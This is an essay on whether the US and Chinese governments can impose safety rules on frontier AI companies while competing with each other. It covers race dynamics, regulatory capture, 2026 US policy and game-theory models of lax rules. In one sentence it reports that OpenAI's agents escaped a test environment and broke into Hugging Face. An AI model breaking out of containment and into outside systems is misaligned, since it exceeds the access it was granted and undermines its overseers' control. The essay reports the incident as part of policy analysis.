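# Can a government regulate AI companies while it competes with other governments?

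## Two contests at once: companies against companies, governments against governments

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. Safety rules for these companies are legal duties to test a model before release, admit outside auditors, report incidents, keep training and release within limits, and hold a model back when a regulator blocks it. The usual argument for such rules is that competing companies have reason to skimp on safety, and a government can stop all of them from doing so at once. But the governments of the United States and China, which have the most power over frontier models, are competing with each other militarily and economically and want their companies to be strong. Each has to decide how far to restrain the companies it relies on.

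### The race between companies

Companies ordinarily have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can hardly judge the safety of a neural network when specialists struggle to explain its decisions. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the system, and a big enough accident would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

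Competition weakens the incentives further. Suppose first place is worth more than second, and second more than third. A company that shifts money and time from testing to development improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their order is about the same as before, but every system is riskier. Each company would have preferred that everyone keep up their testing, but a company that does so alone falls behind. Economists call this a collective action problem. When it weakens safety standards, it is commonly called a race to the bottom.

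The argument depends on a real advantage to coming first, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one. Patents, secrecy and early access to scarce hardware and talent favour the first company, but later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. The argument does not require a finish line, because companies that only want to stay ahead have the same reason to hurry as long as the gaps between them are small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition does not always lower safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

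People inside the companies say they are in a race of this kind. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (the blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma,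 in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

This testimony comes from interested parties. Blaming rivals gives a company a convenient excuse for its own haste, and some insiders do not accept it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf sees this as a reason not to leave the industry in charge of slowing AI development.

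### Why a government is the usual remedy

The companies could try to make a pact, but it would bind only those that signed, and an agreement between rivals to hold back may violate competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for slower progress, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law avoids both problems, and it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as Amodei writes in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Amodei had gone further in January 2026, writing in lines reproduced by Lockwood that the commercial race would only heat up and that legislation was the sole solution.

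Other industries partly support this. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised "the bottom" to a level the public accepts.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two firms that invest in one technology and share the profit. If a regulator requires slightly more safety of each firm than it would choose by itself, both firms can end up better off and the technology safer, because each can count on the other's investment. The rule acts as a commitment device, and the firms would pay for it, up to the value of what they gain. But a weak rule can lead one firm to cut its safety work until the product barely complies, making the product less safe than it would have been with no rule.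 Because the two firms are partners in a product, the model is more useful for understanding the value of binding promises than for understanding a race between rivals. The risk that weak rules will reduce safety still matters for any government considering them.

All of this assumes that the government does not care who wins. The US government may well be indifferent to whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first, and a rule that binds both does not change which one is ahead. But the rule does not bind Chinese companies. If it slows American companies at all, it slows them relative to Chinese ones, which puts the US government in the same position as the company that kept testing when its competitors did not.

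US officials have reasoned this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried regulation would lose "the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, in turn, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

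Competition between governments is harder to restrain than competition between companies, because a government can bind all the companies under it but no higher authority can bind governments. Askell and colleagues identified part of this problem in 2019, when they warned that AI companies can relocate, so national rules might lead countries to compete for them by regulating less. A government that fears military defeat has a stronger motive to regulate less, even if no company threatens to leave.

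### The government's several roles

A government has other relations with its AI companies besides rivalry. A Harvard course description quoted in The American Prospect (2026) divides American and Chinese AI policy into a "promote" side (such as public investment and national champions), a "protect" side (such as export controls), and guardrails. A single government does all three, often to the same company in the same year.

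| Role | Pull against strict rules | Pull towards strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It depends on the companies for technical knowledge | It answers to the public when a model does harm |
| Customer | It wants the newest capabilities soon | It needs products that work, and can write conditions into contracts |
| Funder | Costly rules may lower the return on its money | It can attach conditions to the money |
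| Promoter of exports | It wants its companies abroad before their rivals | Foreign buyers may prefer products they trust |
| Rival of other governments | It fears losing its lead, the time by which its best models are ahead | It fears theft of models and attacks that use them |

On balance the last four roles favour speed, though each has exceptions. A government can also have a large stake in the industry without owning any of it. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth sits in those shares. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees the industry as both critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market. In November 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman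 whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). This is only one episode, and it concerns chips rather than models, but in it the government's role as promoter outweighed a serious security concern.

Security concerns have also led the same administration to oversee AI companies more closely. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit old, undetected flaws in widely used software, the administration took on what Axios called an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. A government that resists general safety rules may still want to learn what a dangerous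 model can do before its rival finds out.

More than one president has mixed these roles. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dates the idea of government as the industry's enabler to the last months of the Biden administration. Wu (2025) finds that technology companies in both China and the United States increasingly act as co-regulators of AI, alongside central and local authorities. Neither state is as separate from the industry as the textbook remedy assumes.

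### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves some interest other than the public's. The classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler, argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce by using it to obtain subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. The firms organise because they have a lot at stake, while each voter loses only a little and ignores the issue. For example, in the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

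Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and that his claim that regulation serves industry "as a rule" is too strong. Business often fights costly regulation and loses. Even his figures on trucks can be explained without industry influence, since thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and also less to fear from heavy trucks. Industry pressure on regulators still exists, but it is stronger in some industries than in others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that strengthen it, all of which AI meets: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulator, and resources in few hands.

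Capture in Stigler's sense often produces *more* regulation, of a kind that established firms can bear and newcomers cannot, which is why opponents of strict AI rules use the word "capture". Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, a remark quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that Stigler had answered the question half a century earlier. The American Conservative says outright that pacing would create a cartel for Anthropic and other incumbents. Amodei replied, Fortune (2026) reported, that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". His reply is fair as far as it goes, but it also means that the charge needs to be answered separately for each bill.

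A government competing with others can weaken its rules without any pressure from industry. When Stigler was writing, the United States limited oil imports, at a cost to the public of some $5 billion a year, officially to keep up domestic supply in case of war. Stigler remarked that this explanation would cause "uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club", since the real purpose was to increase the oil companies' profits. With AI, the fear of a rival may be sincere. Officials who believe that the country with the best models will dominate the others have their own reason to keep rules weak, even if no AI company lobbies them. Stigler allowed for something like this when he wrote that an industry may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes".

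Limits on campaign money, disclosure of lobbying and a bar on officials taking industry jobs all target companies' influence over regulators. They do little to restrain a president or a defence ministry that wants to win the contest with other governments.

In practice the two kinds mix, because companies know what officials fear. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, who in 2019 answered complaints about the power of American technology companies by pointing to Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same argument in AI companies' later submissions to the US government, including Anthropic's request that agencies "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Outsiders can seldom tell whether an official who repeats the argument was persuaded by the companies or already believed it.

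In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace, and the president dismissed the idea. This is some evidence that Washington does not simply do what AI companies ask, although companies can lobby for something different from what they say in public. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Even so, the administration's resistance is hard to explain unless it has some aim of its own.

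### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. Members of Congress have proposed several bills and drafts, some with support from both parties, but AP found no consensus on what to enact or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump opposes binding rules. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord that month, days after several of the companies' leaders had asked for a slower pace. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation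 but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

### Three diagnoses and four remedies

People who agree on these facts draw three different conclusions. Bessent and Johnson hold that a country in such a contest *should* keep its rules light, because losing would do more harm than the rules prevent. A more pessimistic view is that the rules *will* be too weak, whatever they should be, because each government has reason to undercut the other, and both end up with less safety than they wanted. The third view is that rules and rivalry are compatible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues for this, and Amodei agrees, since he thinks the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. His company, Anthropic, also insists that democracies must lead in AI, so it has an interest in safety rules being compatible with that lead. Much depends on how much a given safety rule actually slows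 AI development.

The proposed remedies depend on where one thinks the pressure comes from. If the problem is that one body both promotes the industry and polices it, the government can separate the two jobs, as several countries did for nuclear power. A separate regulator would still belong to a government that wants to win, so a second group of proposals covers the regulator's design: who appoints its head, who pays for it, and what it must do when a model fails a test. Other proposals would have the rules come from outside the national government, for instance from American states or foreign jurisdictions, though a national law could override the states. The last approach addresses the rivalry itself through agreements between the competing governments, including rules that bind one side only while the other keeps a matching rule. Such agreements require each side to check what the other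 is doing inside its data centres.

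## The view that a country in a contest should regulate lightly

Donald Trump began his second term by cancelling President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. Days later he told officials to change any policy that might hold back AI development. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say the idea of a race with China was central to this change. They think the idea is wrong, but many officials sincerely believe it.

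### What its holders say

The fullest official statement of this view is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from its researchers, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. For regulation, this means private companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", a line Construction Dive quotes.

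Vice President J.D. Vance had made the case in more general terms that February, at an international AI summit in Paris. The Washington Times (2025) reported his remark that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he also said safety concerns do not all "go out the window". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that people may build new technology without first proving it safe, and the law deals with harms as they appear.

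In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, went further when he ordered the military to build AI into a range of its systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Hegseth was talking about military AI, not rules for companies, but he admitted more openly than his colleagues that moving fast carries risks.

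When Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 about losing the race to China, he was arguing specifically against an emergency session of Congress. The Straits Times reported that he wanted lawmakers to handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies, without panic. Business Standard quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", questions the motives of those who want rules, and in an October 2025 post on X he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

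Some people agree that losing the contest would do serious harm but reject the idea that a country should therefore regulate lightly. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, has warned that if the United States falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. He also said in September 2026 that Congress must act on AI safety if Trump would not.

### The argument and its premises

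Put together, these statements make an argument in four steps:

1. AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
2. China will not hold back, whatever the United States does.
3. Safety rules slow the country that adopts them.
4. A country that adopts them therefore risks losing, and losing is a greater danger than moving too fast.

People who hold this view fear that a foreign lead in AI could leave a country unable to defend itself, whereas a foreign lead in cars means lost jobs and profits. Vance has said that if Americans paused for safety, they might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they see no difference in kind between a lead in AI and a lead in any other competitive industry. They think the government should weigh the benefits of leading against the harm AI products do, as it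 could with cars or prescription drugs.

China's leaders do talk about AI as a strategic prize. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership to take the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi again called AI strategic, but he also warned of its "unprecedented risks and challenges". Speeches like these are good evidence that China wants to compete, but weaker evidence that it would refuse every limit, including one that bound both sides.

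Abiri calls the whole argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as a bet that a country can win first and tidy up later. In his analysis the bet makes sense only if three premises are all true:

- **A lead lasts.** A burst of speed without rules must open a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- **Rules slow companies.** Licences, compulsory testing and disclosure must cost enough time to matter in the race, so that removing them brings a real gain.
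- **Speed makes the country safer on balance.** Getting there first must add more security than hasty, lightly supervised deployment takes away.

Abiri reconstructs the doctrine as a critic and believes that all three are false. In his version, each extra month of speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk from near-term oversight. Vance, Johnson and Hegseth did not go that far in the remarks above. A moderate supporter could say only that delay is a serious disadvantage in a contest, and that a rule should prevent enough harm to justify the delay. This supporter would still oppose many rules, but would accept those that cause little delay, such as a duty to report accidents.

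The view also may not need a lead that lasts. Even Abiri concedes that a single year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, for example by letting a country secure its critical infrastructure. Supporters also give reasons to expect a longer lead. Frontier models need data centres costing billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from China, and customers find it expensive to switch once a model is built into their software. A small head start might also grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, though Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would grow for long because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

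A government that mainly fears being dominated may also want to regulate lightly, because if leads disappear within months, a country that stops to test may fall behind within months. But a country that can fall behind quickly can presumably catch up quickly too. The important question for both sides is whether the country in front could do something irreversible in the meantime. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win a military race is to disable the rival for good, by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. If officials mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so in public.

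The premise that speed makes a country safer is the hardest to settle by argument. Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either. Abiri objects that a country racing ahead also supplies its enemies, because rivals soon obtain the same dangerous capabilities, before its own safeguards are in place. A supporter can answer that those capabilities will arrive anyway, and that a country is better off facing them with stronger models of its own.

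### Who should decide, and who gains from rules

Nobody can yet put reliable numbers on these dangers, but somebody still has to choose between them. The democratic argument for leaving that choice to elected leaders, even when they choose speed, is that voters give a president and a legislature the job of ranking dangers that have no common measure. Experts on AI safety know a great deal about one of those dangers, but that does not entitle them to decide how it ranks against defeat by a foreign power. On this argument, a government that puts national survival first has made a legitimate judgement, and voters can replace it if they disagree. Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs is a crude form of the same idea. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center makes a more careful case in The Blaze (2026), arguing that "AI safety" must not become a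 reason to let unelected experts decide which technologies Americans may build. He also fears that an international regime would import speech restrictions from governments that the US Constitution does not bind.

The democratic argument supports whoever holds office, so it would equally support a Congress that passed strict rules. It is also unclear whether the present policy reflects what voters want. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the administration's approach as at odds with most of the country. Voters also cannot judge how officials rank the dangers when officials keep that ranking secret.

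Another common argument for light rules is that regulation protects established firms from newcomers, which would be a concern even if China had no AI industry. Czerniawski adds that large firms also have more influence over common standards. He also distrusts the people who warn about AI's dangers. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and today that model looks primitive. Czerniawski concludes that Amodei is free to slow his own company if he wants to go slower.

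The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to ask for evidence with each new warning, though we can learn little from it about models that can break into computer networks. The advice to slow down alone runs into the collective action problem. The worry about new competitors has more force, but it depends on how legislators write the rule. A duty that applies only to developers of frontier models does not bind a start-up until it becomes one of them. Czerniawski does want companies to isolate their test environments, restrict access, improve monitoring and answer for concrete failures. He objects to using fear of what someone might eventually build to justify open-ended limits on everyone.

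### The executive order and the voluntary review

The administration has not left the companies entirely alone. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), models such as Anthropic's Mythos had crossed a threshold that no administration could ignore. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recounts that in late May 2026 the White House seemed ready to sign an executive order on the subject and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed it.

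Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. One change shortened the time the government could have with a new model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR.

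The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but also says that advanced AI brings new national security concerns. It sets deadlines for government agencies to take measures such as strengthening the defences of their own networks and setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the repairs. Officials must also devise a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted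 partners who get it next. A final clause says that nothing in these provisions authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

Officials took two months to turn the order into a working framework, and on 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. They did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporting such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The review reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, although a person familiar with the briefing said that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Developers hand over a model when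 it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies examine it in a secure environment, and the developer's own staff may have only limited access to it during the review. This limit on staff access is stricter than many earlier proposals, which ignored how companies use their own unreleased models.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review could hardly have reached those companies anyway, but the gap is awkward because China is supposed to be the reason for the policy.

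Some critics want more law. Just Security approves of testing models before release but says the order's main flaw is that it is voluntary, so it cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to handle oversight so that people could see and question it.

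People who want less government also disliked the review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that had praised Vance's speech, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Smaller companies feared that customers would prefer models with the government's apparent approval. This is the entrenchment argument applied to a voluntary scheme. A newcomer can't learn what it must do from a private understanding between officials and a few large companies, as it at least could from a published law.

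### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

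The one-page accord describes four layers of controls and audits. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and oversee the fixes. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

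When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks compared the accord's wording with that of the committee's own agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that its signatories "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. According to the former official, government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The accord uses the firmer word "will" only when it promises meetings. The former official also found it less detailed than the voluntary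 commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

Other critics list what the accord leaves out. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Business Standard adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky observes that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", and the psychologist Gary Marcus observes that it does not mention pacing, which several signatories had just asked for.

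The most serious of these gaps is probably that the audits are secret. A pledge could ease the pressure to cut safety work if each signatory could see that the others were keeping it, but they can't see this from audits that stay inside each company.

In the accord's defence, Trump said that the companies were "going to police themselves". The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and that Musk said the executives had agreed to grade each other's homework, which was better than grading only their own. Musk's description overstates the accord, which asks for an outside auditor of each company's own choosing and gives rivals no right to inspect one another. Amodei repeated Trump's line about winning and added that "we can win safely if we do this right", a remark quoted in Rediff's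 *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

The best evidence that AI companies can police themselves came the day before the signing, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's internal safety tests. No law required OpenAI to give up a launch in the middle of a race. But OpenAI had written the standard, run the tests and judged the results, and the accord would not penalise it for releasing a future model that failed them.

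## Why a competing government may choose weak rules: the formal argument

Two governments can each judge their own interest correctly and still end up with weaker rules than either wants. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists studying trade and pollution worked out how this happens, and later researchers built similar models of races to develop dangerous technology. The models are useful because they specify what must be true for weak rules to be the rational choice, and some of those conditions are doubtful for AI. They cannot predict what a particular government will do.

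### How a subsidy can win foreign sales

In textbook trade theory, a country loses by subsidising its exports, because its taxpayers pay to make goods cheaper for foreigners. Brander and Spencer (1984) showed in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* that the subsidy can pay for itself when only a few firms make the product and sell it for more than it costs to produce.

Their model has one firm in each of two countries. The firms make identical products and sell them only in a third country. Each decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Before the firms decide, a government can promise its own firm a subsidy of *s* on every unit. If the home firm sells *x* and the foreign firm sells *y*, the home firm's profit is

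*x* · *p*(*x* + *y*) − *c*(*x*) + *s* · *x*

where *p* is the price, which falls as total sales rise, and *c* is the cost of production. The country's gain is this profit minus what taxpayers spent, so the subsidy itself cancels out. What remains is its effect on the foreign firm. A subsidised firm is sure to produce more, so its rival does best to produce less, and the home firm takes over some profitable sales. The price also falls, but if the subsidy is small the extra sales are always worth more than that.

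The home firm could not do this alone. If it announced a higher output, its rival would not believe it, because without the subsidy the firm would have reason to cut back again. The government's subsidy makes the announcement credible. The best subsidy leads the firm to produce as much as it would if it could commit to an output before its rival responded.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from these papers, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the price is 120 − *Q*, where *Q* is total sales, and each unit costs 30 to make. Without subsidies, each firm sells 30 units and earns 900. If one government pays its firm 22.5 per unit, that firm sells 45 units, its country gains 1,012.5 after paying for the subsidy, and the foreign firm's profit falls to about 506. But the other government can also subsidize its firm. When each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both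 pay 18 per unit and each country gains 648, less than the 900 it would gain without subsidies. The buyers in the third country benefit most.

One government giving up its subsidy does not help, because the other has no reason to follow. Brander and Spencer conclude that both governments would gain from an agreement to subsidise less, but that each would be tempted to cheat on it.

*International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, a companion paper by Spencer and Brander, applied the same reasoning to subsidies for research and development. This case is closer to AI, where much of the competition takes place before there is anything to sell. Again, each government has reason to subsidise, but together they do worse than they could.

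### Weak rules as a hidden subsidy

A safety rule that raises a firm's costs has much the same effect on its sales as a tax on its output, so relaxing the rule works like a subsidy. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett added pollution to the model to see whether governments would use weak standards in this way. *Trade and the Environment*, a survey by Sturm (2003), sets out the assumptions. Each country has one firm, which exports everything it makes, and the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Pollution harms only the country that produces it. Each government can tax or limit emissions but has no other way to help its firm.

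A government with no foreign rival would tighten its standard until the cost of a little more strictness equaled the harm it prevented. Loosening the standard slightly from that point would leave the country about as well off, because the firm's savings would roughly equal the harm from the extra pollution. With a foreign rival, loosening also makes that rival cut its output, so the government gains by setting a weaker standard than it otherwise would. Economists call this "environmental dumping". When both governments do it, each country has more pollution and gets a lower export price, and both would gain from tightening their standards together.

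The same argument works if the harm comes from an inadequately tested AI model. But weak rules, unlike subsidies, also harm society by increasing pollution, as Withagen, Florax and Mulatu (2007) mention in *Optimal Environmental Policy Differentials in Open Economies under Emissions Constraints*. A government that can use either would usually do better to pay the subsidy.

### A worked example

The next example is also invented, and it keeps the price at 120 − *Q*. A unit costs 30 under lax rules and 45 under strict ones, because testing is expensive. In Cournot competition each firm then makes

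*q* = (120 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3

and earns *q*². If both countries are lax, each firm makes 30 units and earns 900. If both are strict, each makes 25 and earns 625. If only one is lax, its firm makes 35 and earns 1,225, while the strict country's firm makes 20 and earns 400.

Now suppose a firm under lax rules does harm worth 200 in its own country and 300 in the other. Each country's payoff, shown below, is its own firm's profit minus the harm the country suffers.

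| Payoff to one country | Other country strict | Other country lax |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rules strict | 625 | 100 |
| Its own rules lax | 1,025 | 400 |

Each government gets more from lax rules whatever the other does. If the other government chooses strict rules, it gets 1,025 from lax rules and 625 from strict ones. If the other chooses lax rules, it gets 400 rather than 100. So both choose lax rules and get 400 each, though each would get 625 if both chose strict rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though nobody has lobbied or misled either government and each has counted all the harm in its own country.

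The harm abroad makes the outcome worse but does not affect the choice. A government cannot stop the 300 that comes from the other country's firm by making its own firm safer, and it ignores the 300 that its own firm does abroad. Only the harm at home matters, and changing that figure changes the game:

- **Below 500,** lax rules are better for each government whatever the other does.
- **Between 500 and 600,** each government prefers the opposite of the other's choice. It relaxes its rules if the other country is strict, and keeps them if the other is lax.
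- **Above 600,** strict rules are better whatever the other does, and the dilemma disappears.

A government that expects a serious disaster on its own territory has a selfish reason to regulate, even if its rival does not. This is probably the best answer to the claim that competition makes strict rules irrational. It works only if the government believes that the harm is large and that strict rules would prevent it.

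The cost of the rules matters as much as the harm. In this example, if a rule adds *d* to the cost of each unit, a government facing a strict rival has a reason to drop it only when the harm at home is below 40 × *d*. The rule above adds 15, so the threshold is 600. If it added less than 5, both governments would keep it even if the harm at home were only 200. How much real safety rules add to costs has to be measured, because it can't be derived from game theory.

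Bessent's remark about pausing implies that the United States might pause if China did, but the trade model doesn't support that. In the example, a lax firm earns 600 more than a strict one when the rival is strict, but only 500 more when the rival is lax, so the incentive to be lax is stronger when the rival is strict. Bessent's argument only works if falling behind is a disaster but staying level is tolerable. Officials may well see AI that way, but then the contest is about security, not export profits.

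"Both lose" also refers only to the two producing countries. Buyers in the third country pay 60 per unit when both producers are lax and 70 when both are strict. The lower price is worth 550 to them, more than the 450 that the producing countries lose together. Dangerous AI might harm the buyers too, and if each lax firm did them more than 50 of harm, the world as a whole would be better off with strict rules. The producing countries lose from both having lax rules only if the harm each suffers, from both firms together, exceeds 275. Below that, the savings are worth more to them than the safety, and they have no reason to agree on stricter rules.

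### Conditions that weaken or reverse the result

The argument for weak rules depends heavily on how firms compete. Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that when firms set prices (Bertrand competition) rather than quantities, the best policy is generally to tax the home firm, not subsidize it. If the home firm's costs rise, it charges more, and its rival can then charge more too, so the two undercut each other less. A government without an export tax can use strict environmental rules to the same effect. Sturm reports that Barrett's own model gives a "race to the top" under price competition, with standards stricter than the harm alone would justify.

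When firms compete on price, a government already near the right standard gains by making it slightly stricter, but this does not mean that every expensive rule pays for itself. Even this limited result depends on the model's assumptions. Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, let firms also invest strategically in research, and found that governments using emission taxes under price competition again set them too low.

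AI companies have features of both models. They commit to capacity years ahead when they build data centres, which resembles competition on quantity, but they also cut prices to win customers from each other. It is therefore hard to tell from trade theory alone whether competition pushes a government towards weaker or stricter rules.

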